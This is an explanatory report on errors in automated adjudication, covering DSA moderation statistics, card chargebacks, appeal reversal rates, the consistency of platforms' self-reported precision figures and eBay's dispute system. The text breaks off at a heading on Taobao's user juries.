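# Errors in Automated Adjudication: Evidence from Marketplace Disputes, Chargebacks, Moderation Appeals and Account Bans

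## How platforms decide disputes by machine

Automated adjudication is the use of software to decide, wholly or mostly, who is right in a dispute or whether someone has broken a rule. Online marketplaces, card networks and social media companies use it mainly because they have far more cases than their staff could read. The largest public count comes from the European Union. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 requires platforms to give users a written statement of reasons when they restrict a post, listing or account, and to file a copy with the European Commission. The Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion of these statements from 367 platforms for the 180 days to early September 2026, and the platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

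Both numbers need to be read with care. Kieran Maynard analysed the database and found that one service, Google Shopping, files the large majority of the statements, almost all of them for product listings of kinds it does not accept. Social media companies seem to rely on software more than the 43% suggests. In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) studied 439 million statements from eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, and found that software enforced the vast majority of the decisions. TikTok alone filed 235 million statements in four months, or about 40,000 for each of the 5,827 human moderators it had reported for the preceding half-year. However, the platforms write these statements themselves, and X reported all of its moderation as manual even though its own transparency reports mentioned automated tools.

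### Two kinds of decision, four systems

Some of these cases are disputes between two parties that a company must decide. On a marketplace, a buyer reports that a parcel never came or that the item is broken. If the buyer and seller don't settle the matter themselves, the marketplace decides whether the buyer gets a refund. Colin Rule, who ran online dispute resolution for eBay and PayPal from 2003 to 2011, wrote in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* (2012) that the systems his team had built were handling more than 60 million disputes a year. That is about 200 times the number of civil cases that reached the US federal district courts in the year to March 2011. The figure is too old to indicate eBay's caseload today.

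Card payments have their own dispute process, the chargeback. A cardholder disputes a payment with the bank that issued the card (the issuer). The issuer can send the payment back to the merchant's bank (the acquirer), which takes the money from the merchant's account. The merchant may contest this with evidence, a step called representment. A merchant who cannot answer the claim bears the loss, and the acquirer bears it only if the merchant's account is empty, according to Visa's *Dispute Management Guidelines for Visa Merchants* (2024). Visa processed 106 million disputes worldwide in 2025, 35% more than in 2019.

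The other kind of case has no opposing party. A platform accuses a user of breaking a rule and then decides whether the user broke it. In the first half of 2025, 99% of moderation decisions in the EU enforced platforms' own terms and conditions rather than acting on reports of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can appeal when a platform removes a post, video or listing. In about two years under the DSA, they contested 165 million decisions through platforms' internal channels, a total that includes some appeals over accounts.

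Removing an account is the heaviest penalty a platform has. YouTube removes a channel after three strikes, or recorded violations, or after a single case of severe abuse, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company took down 10.9 million accounts in 2025 for links to scam centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East. That figure covers only one kind of offence at one company, and because Meta describes the takedowns as the product of investigations, it gives little indication of how many of the accounts were picked out by software.

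### One case from start to finish

Suppose a man in Lyon restores old kitchen knives. He posts a video of himself sharpening one, and the platform forbids the sale of weapons. The platform's software checks every upload, and a report from another user can also trigger a check. The software can match the file against material the platform has already banned, which is how platforms usually catch terrorist footage and copyrighted film, or it can predict from past cases how likely a new item is to break a rule. The knife video is new, so the software uses prediction, and it rates the video as likely to break a rule. It then removes the video and records a strike against the man's account without anyone having watched the video.

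When a platform acts against a video posted by a user who lives in the EU, it owes the user a statement of reasons. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), in the final text from the Council of the EU, requires the statement to include the facts behind the decision, the rule in question, whether software detected the video or took part in the decision, and how the user can contest it. Software may have done everything up to this point, including producing the notice.

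He then has at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. This internal complaint is the first stage at which the law requires human involvement. Qualified staff must supervise the decision, and the platform may not reach it "solely on the basis of automated means". This wording still allows software to recommend an answer and an employee to approve it. The second review is also not independent. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta authors, points out that the second reviewer works with the same policy, training and tools as the system that made the first decision.

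How much human attention a dispute gets depends on the company and the stakes. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises that people will make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, while it moves routine enforcement towards AI. The same day, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back its use of contractors who review posts.

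If the platform turns him down, he can take the case to an out-of-court dispute body, an independent organisation that a national regulator has certified. This is the first time people outside the company can review the video, but the platform often doesn't send it to them. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes a large number of default decisions, in which the body rules for the user because the platform never supplied the content. These decisions don't establish whether the content broke a rule. Even a ruling on the merits does not bind the platform, but the man can go to court at any stage.

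The last step is to undo the penalty. The platform has to remove the strike as well as restore the video, or the uploader stays one step closer to losing his account over a violation that never happened. The DSA requires a platform that upholds a complaint to reverse its decision without undue delay, but its article on complaints provides no compensation for the viewers or customers he lost in the meantime. These rights apply only in the EU, where micro and small companies are mostly exempt from the duty to hear appeals.

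A card dispute goes through much the same stages, except that the money can move before the merchant has answered. According to Qualpay's *Visa Dispute Workflows* (a payment processor's help page), Visa's software checks whether a fraud or authorization dispute is valid, and the merchant's account then automatically loses the disputed amount. Unlike the software that removed the knife video, Visa's applies fixed rules to payment records rather than estimating a probability. For example, it blocks a customer's fraud claim if the network's records show that a chip terminal read the card's chip (Visa, 2017). Its errors therefore come from false records or rules that don't fit the facts, rather than from bad estimates.

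Complaints about goods that never arrived or arrived broken are harder to settle from records. The issuer fills in a questionnaire, the two banks exchange evidence, and Visa makes a final ruling if they still disagree. People read much of this evidence, but software increasingly helps them. In 2026 Visa announced tools including one that drafts merchants' responses with generative AI and another that summarises merchants' documents for bank analysts, so a bank employee may soon decide a dispute using one program's summary of what another program wrote.

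### False positives, false negatives and the threshold

Such a system can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an action against a person, post or listing that broke no rule, such as the removal of the knife video. A false negative is a real violation that the system let pass, or a valid claim that it rejected. When a platform enforces its own rules, a false positive hurts the accused user and a false negative hurts whoever the scam or threat reaches. In a dispute between two parties, neither outcome is the cautious choice, because a wrongly granted refund costs the seller money and a wrongly refused one costs the buyer.

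Software that predicts violations produces a score, and someone at the company has to choose the threshold for acting on it. Suppose the software accurately gives each of 1,000 posts a 95% chance of breaking a rule, and each of another 1,000 a 70% chance. Then 50 posts in the first batch and 300 in the second are innocent. A platform that removes everything above 90% takes down 50 innocent posts and leaves up 700 violations. Lowering the threshold to 60% catches those 700 violations but raises the number of innocent posts removed to 350. With the same scores, changing the threshold cannot reduce both errors at once.

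Human review offers a way around this. In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) analyze a system with two thresholds, in which the software decides alone when a score is very high or very low and people decide everything in between. In the two batches, having people check the posts that score 70% leaves 50 wrongful removals and no missed violations, but requires 1,000 human reviews. If the aim is to maximize correct decisions, reviewers are most useful on the posts that score closest to 50%, where the software is least sure.

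The result depends on two generous assumptions, that the scores are accurate and that reviewers never make mistakes. It also depends on what the platform wants to maximise. Muric and Minton's main formula counts the violations caught within a fixed review budget. Under this formula, a platform could get a perfect result by pushing both thresholds towards zero and removing nearly everything, because it doesn't count wrongful removals. They note that a platform can count all correct decisions instead, or weight each error differently. The platform can calculate the best thresholds once someone has set those weights, but the calculation can't determine how heavily a wrongly removed video should count compared with a missed threat.

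When the pandemic sent YouTube's reviewers home in 2020, the company had to choose between limiting removals to what the remaining staff could check and letting software remove more videos without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explained that the company chose to rely more on software, knowing that it would also remove some videos that broke no rules. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Across the site, YouTube removed 11 million videos in the second quarter, more than twice as many as in the first, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020).

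TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos. That is about half of the appeals, up from about 25% in the previous quarter. Users appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so these counts don't show how many wrongly removed videos stayed down. To limit the harm to creators from mistakes, YouTube stopped issuing strikes for removals that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that the video broke its rules.

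### Small error rates at platform volume

Even a low error rate does a lot of damage across millions of cases. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that one million removals would include about 10,000 mistakes at 99% accuracy and 20,000 at 98%.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted on Facebook and Instagram in the quarter. At a rate of 0.1%, every 100 billion items would include 100 million wrongful removals. About one in ten removals in that quarter was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives slightly better figures for the end of June 2026, with about 91% of removals correct on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures count posts, and one user can lose several.

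The two rates differ so much because most posts break no rule. In a hypothetical set of one billion posts, 5 million break a rule, and the software removes 4.5 million of them. It also wrongly removes one in every thousand of the other 995 million, or 995,000 posts. As a result, 18% of the posts the platform took down should have stayed up. That share rises as violations become rarer, even if the software is no less accurate.

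Software errors also tend to occur in clusters, because a fault in a shared program affects every case it handles until someone notices, whereas a careless reviewer affects only their own cases. In the last quarter of 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called "a very brief period".

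## What a reversal rate can and cannot measure

A reversal rate is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes. By the European Commission's count, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested through internal complaints under the DSA. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calls the rate for internal complaints "the closest thing the DSA gives us to a self-graded error rate".

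The reversal rate can be far from the actual error rate. Reviewers see only the cases that someone contested, and a user who lost a post unfairly has more reason to complain than one who knew the post was forbidden. Reviewers also make mistakes. A short formula shows how much these two problems matter.

### How appeals produce a reversal rate

Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in a month with a precision, p, of 0.95, meaning that 95% of the removals are correct and 5,000 are mistakes. Let a_w be the share of wrongly sanctioned users who appeal, and a_r the share of rightly sanctioned users who appeal. If a_w is 20% and a_r is 2%, the platform receives 1,000 appeals against mistaken removals and 1,900 against correct ones. Most of the appeals should therefore fail, even though wrongly sanctioned users are ten times as likely to appeal as rightly sanctioned users.

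Next, let s be the chance that review reverses a wrong decision, and f the chance that it reverses a right one. With s at 90% and f at 5%, the reviewers rightly restore 900 posts and wrongly restore another 95. They have changed 995 of 2,900 decisions, so the reversal rate R is 34%, while the error rate is 5%. For any values:

R = [(1−p)·a_w·s + p·a_r·f] / [(1−p)·a_w + p·a_r]

The reversal rate is the share of all decisions that end in a reversal divided by the share that users appeal.

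R is guaranteed to equal the error rate, 1−p, if both groups appeal equally often and the reviewers are always right. Otherwise, R can change even when the platform's first decisions stay the same. If the platform makes its appeal button easier to find and the guilty users' appeal rate doubles to 4%, R falls to 23%. If the reviewers become careless and catch only 30% of the mistakes that reach them, R falls to 14%, so a platform could lower its reversal rate by reviewing appeals badly.

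Changes over time can tell us a bit more. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy looks at Meta's figures for adult nudity in late 2024, when the company's enforcement actions roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta was removing at least some more innocent posts, which seems right, although more lenient review could have produced the same pattern. He doesn't derive a precision figure from this, because many innocent users never appeal and the tendency to appeal varies between groups. In 2019, outside experts commissioned by Facebook similarly advised the company to publish its reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

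Courts have the same problem. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the cases that reach trial are unrepresentative of all disputes, because the parties tend to settle when both can see who would win, which leaves the close cases. Under their assumptions, plaintiffs win about half of these trials as the share of disputes going to trial becomes small, however strong or weak claims are in general. There is no reason to expect 50% on platforms, because the model assumes two sides with similar stakes who can bargain, whereas a complaint to a platform is free and the platform normally rules on it without bargaining. But on platforms too, the win rate depends heavily on which cases people choose to fight.

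### What platforms report about their own accuracy

Regulators can ask platforms for error rates directly instead of inferring them from appeals. The DSA requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. But Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, showed that a poor filter can have high accuracy. They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 6% of them toxic. The filter found only a third of the toxic comments, and 42% of what it removed was harmless. Its accuracy, the share of all comments it handled correctly, was still nearly 95%, because most comments were harmless and the filter left most of those alone. Wei and colleagues therefore want platforms to report precision (the share of removed comments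 that are real violations) and recall (the share of real violations that the system catches) separately.

The EU's reporting template now asks for both. However, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets no formula for them and leaves each platform to justify its choice of indicator. The first reports on this template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared them with the 630 million statements of reasons that eight large platforms filed for the same months. The platforms gave these figures for their own automated moderation:

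| Service | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube (advertisements) | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 |

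By this account, Facebook's software is 100% accurate but misses almost half of all violations, the same problem the keyword filter has. YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is harder to interpret. Taken literally, it means that YouTube's software catches 15 of every 10,000 violations in user content. YouTube also reported about 30 million actions against user content under its own rules. If software took nearly all of them, that recall would imply roughly 17 billion violations in six months, or 36 for every YouTube user in the EU. Presumably YouTube calculated its recall in some unusual way.

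Snapchat reports a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84, which can't all come from the same set of decisions. That precision and recall imply about 12 errors for every 100 violations the software correctly catches, so accuracy would be at least 0.89. Snapchat must have used different samples for the different figures, or weighted them differently.

TikTok's figures are consistent only if about 96% of the items behind them broke a rule. Such a sample would not represent the platform as a whole, where TikTok removes about 0.5% of uploads worldwide, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok's recall of 0.938 also matches another number in its report. According to Social Media Today, automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review. If these are the same statistic, the "recall" measures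 how much of TikTok's enforcement is automatic and excludes violations that nobody found.

A reported accuracy rate can depend heavily on how it is measured. For the first half of 2025, before the template applied, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported an accuracy rate of 99.2%. Six months later the figure was 91.8%, which would mean about ten times the error rate. It is much more likely that TikTok changed what it was measuring. Tessa, Amram, Monreale and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation*, had already criticized many platforms for not clearly explaining how they compile their statistics.

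Meta has published two sets of precision figures for overlapping periods. Its EU reports give 0.96 for automated moderation on Facebook and 0.97 on Instagram. For all removals worldwide in the third quarter of 2025, Meta claimed only "more than 90%" for Facebook and "more than 87%" for Instagram. Both sets could be right, since they cover different decisions, but readers could conclude that Instagram is wrong 3% of the time or 13% of the time, depending on which set they read.

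Even the number of decisions is uncertain. The reports and the Commission's database should show the same number of actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms. Trujillo and colleagues found 258.7 million such actions in TikTok's report and 169.2 million in the database. For YouTube's user content, the report lists 30 million and the database lists 170,000. X reported 20.9 million but filed no matching statements. Facebook's two totals are fairly close, at 172 million and 184 million. The mismatches may arise partly because separate teams prepare the two sets of data, as Trujillo and colleagues suspect happened at X.

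The reports themselves are hard to interpret. Trujillo and colleagues count 19.8 million of these actions in Snapchat's report, while Maynard's *Two Readings of “Own Initiative” on DSA Table 6* gives 11.3 million for the same period. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, most of the largest platforms published another round of reports in August 2026, so some of these faults may no longer exist.

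### The TikTok figures for late 2025

TikTok is a useful test because it reports very high precision but also reverses many decisions. Its precision was 0.976, which a company statement quoted by Social Media Today describes as the share of automated enforcement decisions "confirmed as correct". According to Maynard's compilation of the EU reports, TikTok handled 15.4 million complaints in the half-year and reversed its decision in 46.2% of them. Maynard's count of 258.7 million actions matches that of Trujillo and colleagues.

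Suppose for now that TikTok's reviewers are always right, so that s = 1 and f = 0. The formula then rearranges to:

a_w / a_r = [R / (1−R)] · [p / (1−p)]

With R = 0.462 and p = 0.976, the first bracket is 0.86 and the second is 40.7. Their product is about 35, so wrongly sanctioned users would have to appeal about 35 times as often as rightly sanctioned users. That ratio is high but perhaps not impossible, since someone who knowingly posted something forbidden may not care enough to appeal.

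If 2.4% of TikTok's 258.7 million actions were wrong, it made 6.2 million mistakes. But it reversed its decision in 46.2% of 15.4 million complaints, or 7.1 million times. Even if every wrongly sanctioned user had appealed and won, about 900,000 reversals would be left unexplained. In the formula, a_w would have to be 115%, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumptions is false.

The figures may cover different things. The 97.6% describes automated decisions, and TikTok took only 220.1 million of its 258.7 million actions by solely automated means. An error rate of 2.4% on those actions gives 5.3 million mistakes. The other 1.8 million would have to come from the remaining 38.6 million actions, an error rate of just under 5%. That rate is quite plausible for decisions where the software's confidence was too low for it to act alone, but the figures still add up only if nearly everyone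 who was wronged complained.

The template also requires a precision figure for content that software *removed*. TikTok removed about 112 million items, a total that Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* says includes comments for the first time. Many of the other actions were presumably milder measures, such as limiting a video's reach, which a precision figure for removals doesn't cover. But the mismatch gets worse if the database's count of actions is right, because a 2.4% error rate on 169.2 million actions gives only 4.1 million mistakes.

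Under the template, platforms also count complaints from people who reported illegal content that the platform then left up. When such a complaint succeeds, TikTok has corrected a false negative, which doesn't belong in a calculation of precision. These cases probably don't account for the gap, because TikTok reported about 96,000 actions following legal notices in the whole half-year, and it would be odd if there were nine times as many successful complaints about rejected notices. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since some of the reversals must concern actions from before July.

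TikTok's worldwide video figures exclude complaints about content left up. In the last quarter of 2025, the company removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe. Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report* gives 204.5 million and 9.0 million for the quarter before. Over the two quarters, reinstatements equaled about 4.6% of removals, nearly double the 2.4% error rate TikTok reports for automated decisions in the EU. TikTok may be more precise in Europe, or with comments than with videos.

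Another explanation is that TikTok's reviewers are lenient. A reviewer who isn't sure may find it easiest to restore a harmless-looking video, especially if the user has supplied context that the software lacked. Suppose the 97.6% is correct for all actions and half of the wrongly sanctioned users appealed, all successfully. TikTok would then have reversed 3.1 million wrong decisions and 4 million correct ones, or about a third of the correct decisions that users appealed. If so, the reversal rate mostly reflects the reviewers' leniency, and some banned material went back up.

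Or the precision figure is simply too high. If the reviewers were always right and every complaint concerned one of the 258.7 million actions, the error rate would depend on how many of the wronged users spoke up:

| Share of wrongly sanctioned users who appealed | Error rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| 20% | 13.8% | 86.2% |
| 6% (the same as everyone else) | 46.2% | 53.8% |

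All four rows produce the same number of actions, complaints and reversals. The first row gives the lowest error rate that fits the data, and it is still above the 2.4% that TikTok reports. Reversal counts are probably most useful for setting a minimum error rate. Agarwal and colleagues call them "conceded" reversals, and if a platform concedes only real mistakes, dividing them by the number of actions gives that minimum. Industry-wide totals, such as the Commission's 30%, can't give a minimum for any one company, and Agarwal and colleagues rule out pooling them for that purpose.

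Different scopes probably explain a good part of TikTok's mismatch, and the worldwide figures suggest that lenient review or an inflated precision figure explains some of the rest. The appeal data can't separate these last two, because R rises both when reviewers reverse more correct decisions and when more of the original decisions are wrong. Someone has to look at the posts to know which happened.

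Comparing platforms by reversal rate is riskier still. YouTube reported the lowest precision for user content of the eight platforms, 0.86, but its reversal rate makes it look far more reliable than TikTok. It reversed only 9.6% of complaints in the same half-year, by Maynard's figures.

### Checking a random sample

An auditor can draw decisions at random from all the platform's actions and ask people to judge each one again, without waiting for appeals. Since the auditor chooses the cases, a_w and a_r drop out of the calculation. For a platform whose true precision is 97.6%, a random sample of only about 3,600 actions would give an estimate within half a percentage point 95% of the time. The sample size needed is almost the same whether the platform took one million actions or 258 million. Wei and colleagues describe estimating precision as statistically simple; the difficult part is judging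 the posts.

It helps if the reviewers don't know what the platform decided or whether the user complained. In an ordinary appeal, the reviewer knows that the platform found a violation, and may be inclined to agree with a colleague or, as perhaps at TikTok, to give the user the benefit of the doubt. An auditor can hide the original decision by mixing removed posts with posts the platform left up. Two people should also judge each post separately, so that the auditor can see how often they disagree.

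In any case, measuring recall requires a sample of the posts that the platform left alone, where violations can be rare. If one in a thousand of these posts breaks a rule, a sample of 3,600 will contain three or four violations, far too few for a good estimate. Wei and colleagues suggest having software score the posts, grouping them into bands by score, and having people label a random sample from each band. The auditor can then do most of the labelling in the bands where violations are hardest to predict. With poor software, people have to label more posts to get an equally precise estimate, but the result isn't biased, because people make the final judgement and each band is weighted by its size.

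Wei and colleagues tried the method on personal attacks in six Reddit forums. In the legal advice forum, it would cut the comments people had to label from about 7,600 to 5,000. In the politics forum, moderators had caught at most 10% of personal attacks. The true share was probably lower because the researchers lacked complete records of removed comments and counted every removal as correct.

Random sampling doesn't remove reviewers' mistakes. An audit reports an error rate of (1−p)·s + p·f, and when p is high the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose p is again 97.6%, and auditors recognise 90% of wrong decisions (s) but also object to 5% of right ones (f). They would report an error rate of 7%, almost three times the true 2.4%. If they knew s and f exactly, they could correct for this. But if they only knew that f was between 4% and 6%, the corrected error rate could be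 anything from 1.2% to 3.5%.

It is also not always clear what "right" means. At least ten people rated each of the news comments that Wei and colleagues used, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of them said so. A comment that five out of ten people find toxic and one that four out of ten find toxic therefore get opposite labels, though the two may hardly differ. Meta had a similar problem in the third quarter of 2025. Its estimates of how much nudity, graphic violence and (on Facebook) bullying people saw went up, and the company attributed this largely to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples.

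When the outside experts asked Facebook for precision and recall in 2019, the company cited ambiguous cases as an argument against publishing them. Davy finds this unconvincing, since the company was already using such measures internally. Ambiguity does limit how precise these figures can be, but it limits reversal rates too, and it is a reason to publish the rate of disagreement between reviewers along with the result. A platform that claims 97.6% should be able to say how often two of its own reviewers give the same answer.

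The largest platforms must already undergo a yearly external audit of their DSA compliance, as KPMG notes. But Maynard writes in *Building a Cross-Platform DSA View* that no outside auditor confirms that the numbers in the transparency reports are accurate. Having someone relabel a few thousand posts would be a minor addition for companies of this size.

Without it, most mistakes may never show up. In the example of 100,000 removals, the platform made 5,000 mistakes and its reviewers corrected 900. They turned down another 100 valid appeals, and in the other 4,000 cases nobody appealed. If the knife restorer in Lyon uploads a different video instead of appealing, the platform's statistics still count his removal as a violation caught. Davy compares this to the "dark figure" in crime statistics, the crimes that nobody reports to the police. Criminologists have to estimate that figure from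 surveys, but a platform has the posts on its own servers and can check them at any time.

The missing cases are also unlikely to be a fair sample of the mistakes. Suppose a platform wrongly removes posts in two languages equally often, but speakers of one can read the appeal form easily and speakers of the other struggle with it. The first group will file most of the appeals and win most of the reversals, so the software will look worse in their language.

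## Marketplace claims between buyers and sellers

A marketplace almost never sees the goods that a buyer and seller are arguing about. It has to rule from tracking records, photographs, messages and the two users' histories, and the sum in dispute is usually too small to pay for an investigation. An auditor can't easily check these rulings later, because a damaged item may already have been thrown away, whereas a removed post stays on the platform's servers.

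### eBay's Resolution Center

eBay's system is unusually well documented, mainly because Colin Rule, who built it, has written about it at length. In *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (2017), Rule estimates that about 1% of purchases led to a problem and that the average dispute concerned $100. Even 1,000 skilled mediators could not have kept up with the tens of millions of cases this produced, so his team wrote software to handle them and kept people for the exceptions.

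The process starts with diagnosis, in which the buyer uses a series of forms to report that the item never came or doesn't match the listing. If the parcel is only a few days late, eBay can tell the buyer how long delivery from that seller's area normally takes, which may resolve the complaint.

Next, the two sides negotiate. The software writes the buyer's first message from the options they picked, because eBay's data showed that an angry opening usually led to an angry exchange. The seller is the first to write freely, because they have more to lose from a bad review. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) gives the deadlines at the time. The buyer had 30 days from delivery to contact the seller. If they had not solved the problem after three business days of talking, the buyer could ask eBay to decide, and eBay ruled within 48 hours.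 It refunded at most the price and the original shipping, so a buyer whose new phone started a house fire could not recover the cost of the damage through eBay.

Fixed rules settle some of the cases that reach this stage. eBay confirmed in 2015 that algorithms ruled on some British disputes, following the same steps as its staff, according to ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015). *E-Commerce Dispute Resolution Prediction* (Tsurel, Doron and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical case. A seller wrote that the parcel was delayed and would soon reach customs, but tracking showed no movement, so the system ruled for the buyer without involving an employee. The accuracy of such a ruling depends on the carrier's scans.

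Employees decide the cases that the rules don't cover. They follow a decision tree, but they also read the messages and look at both users' histories. Some cases take so long that an employee can finish only a handful an hour. In one case, a buyer claimed that a $142.99 BlackBerry phone had arrived as an empty box and sent pictures of the box. The employee found that the buyer had eight open cases about empty boxes, all for similar items, and ruled for the seller. Either side can appeal, and a second employee sometimes reverses the decision after seeing new information.

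A separate process, run entirely by software, handles sellers' complaints about auction winners who don't pay. The buyer has seven days to respond. The seller can end the discussion at any point and give the buyer a strike, and eBay suspends buyers who collect too many strikes too quickly. Buyers can appeal. eBay automatically grants every first appeal, though it doesn't tell buyers this, and staff read only the later ones. Rule reports that 98% of appeals concern a first strike, so at least 98% succeed without anyone reviewing the case.

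The reversal rate of this process therefore does not show how many strikes are wrong. The design is still quite sensible, because forgiving one strike probably does little harm to eBay and its sellers, and a buyer who keeps failing to pay soon has to convince a person. It also saves a great deal of work. Rule mentions only a few thousand manual appeals a year, although the figure in the 2014 article he co-wrote is tens of thousands.

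These unpaid auctions help explain the often-repeated claim, found in PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes*, that 90% of eBay's disputes involve no human. Del Duca and colleagues count tens of millions of unpaid-item cases among about 60 million disputes a year, and many other buyers and sellers settle between themselves. The 90% doesn't mean that software ruled on nine in ten contested refunds. Tsurel and colleagues, three of whom worked at eBay, wrote in 2020 that people still resolved most disputes, presumably meaning the disputes that eBay had to decide.

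Users also looked for ways to exploit each new rule. Some sellers kept the money from a completed sale but told eBay that the buyer had cancelled, so that eBay would refund their fee. eBay stopped this by asking the buyer to confirm the cancellation. It also changed the listing form to make sellers state their return terms more clearly, and disputes about returns fell by almost 30% in the next quarter.

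### Buyers' activity after a dispute

Rule had to justify the system to executives who cared about profit, so he measured whether buyers came back. In a 2012 article, he divided each buyer's spending in the three months after a given month by their spending in the three months before it. The ratio was about 108% for buyers who filed no dispute in that month, 114% for those who filed one, and 117% for those who reached a friendly settlement. Even buyers who lost their case increased their spending more than buyers who had no dispute. The only exception was buyers whose cases took more than six weeks, who made up less than 1% of the accounts.

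Rule concludes that people trust a marketplace more once they have seen it deal with a problem. He had built the system, and by 2012 he was running a company that sold dispute resolution, so he had an interest in this result. The comparison is also weak because disputes did not occur at random. The effect was much stronger for buyers filing their first dispute, many of whom may have been newcomers whose spending was rising anyway.

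Tsurel and colleagues found that buyers became less active after a dispute. They took 532,552 buyers with exactly one dispute in a 15-week period and compared their purchases in the seven weeks before and after it. Buyers who won made 86% as many purchases as before, and buyers who lost made 82% as many. Among the losers, 12% bought nothing in the seven weeks after the dispute, against 9% of the winners. But the study had no comparison group of buyers without disputes. Purchases also rose just before the dispute, as expected, because buyers must place an order before they can dispute it, so some of the later fall is a return to normal.

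In both studies, buyers who won stayed a little more active than buyers who lost, which gives a marketplace a mild commercial reason to side with buyers. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Online Dispute Resolution Moves From E-Commerce to the Courts*, Rule says that eBay users would rather lose quickly than win slowly, and that "slowly" meant 12 days. His 2012 article adds that the company could easily raise its satisfaction scores by automatically paying more claims, though the gain soon disappeared if the payments stopped. None of these figures depends on whether the rulings were correct.

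### Predicting what staff will decide

Tsurel and colleagues studied how well software could predict eBay employees' rulings. They collected 72,023 disputes from eBay's US site between 2010 and 2019 and described each one with 937 features, including the type of claim, the price, the seller's rating, the buyer's earlier disputes and the wording of the messages. They kept only cases in which an employee had actively ruled for one side, which excluded settlements, partial refunds and rulings against a party who hadn't replied. Sellers won 59.6% of the remaining cases.

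The best model, which combined many decision trees, predicted 86% of the rulings correctly, compared with 60% for always guessing that the seller wins. When it predicted a win for the seller, it was right 89% of the time, and it correctly predicted 88% of the sellers' wins. Its AUROC was 0.94, which means that 94% of the time it would rate the seller's chances higher in a randomly chosen case that the seller won than in one that the buyer won.

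However, the study scored the model against employees' decisions, and employees make mistakes. If they are right 90% of the time, a model that matches 86% of their rulings could be right in anywhere from 76% to 96% of cases, depending on whether it disagrees with them when they are right or when they are wrong. eBay assigned only one employee to each case. A team leader told the researchers that employees would mostly agree with one another, but the study didn't test this.

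Some of the signals the model used have little to do with the goods. Using only details from sellers' profiles, such as their city, currency and number of email accounts, it reached an AUROC of 0.82. Perhaps sellers with certain profiles send worse goods, or perhaps eBay's staff distrust them. The data can't separate the two explanations, and either way an honest seller whose profile resembles a bad seller's would start at a disadvantage. Most marks of both politeness and rudeness in a buyer's first message were also associated with a higher chance of losing.

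The model was less accurate on cases that had been appealed more often. It predicted 96% of rulings correctly in cases with no appeal, 88% in cases with one and 80% in cases with two. (These figures average at least 92% across all cases, so they can't come from the same calculation as the overall accuracy of 86%.) In many of the appealed cases, a second employee had reversed the first one's decision, so the "correct" ruling that the model had to predict was itself in doubt.

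Tsurel and colleagues intended the model to advise employees, and they added a display that shows which facts led to each prediction. They also cite research in which people tended to follow such advice instead of their own judgement. If eBay's staff did the same, their rulings would move towards the model's predictions, and those rulings would become training data for the next model. Today's language models can interpret the messages far better than this study's text classifier, but training one on staff rulings would create the same problem.

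### Taobao's user juries

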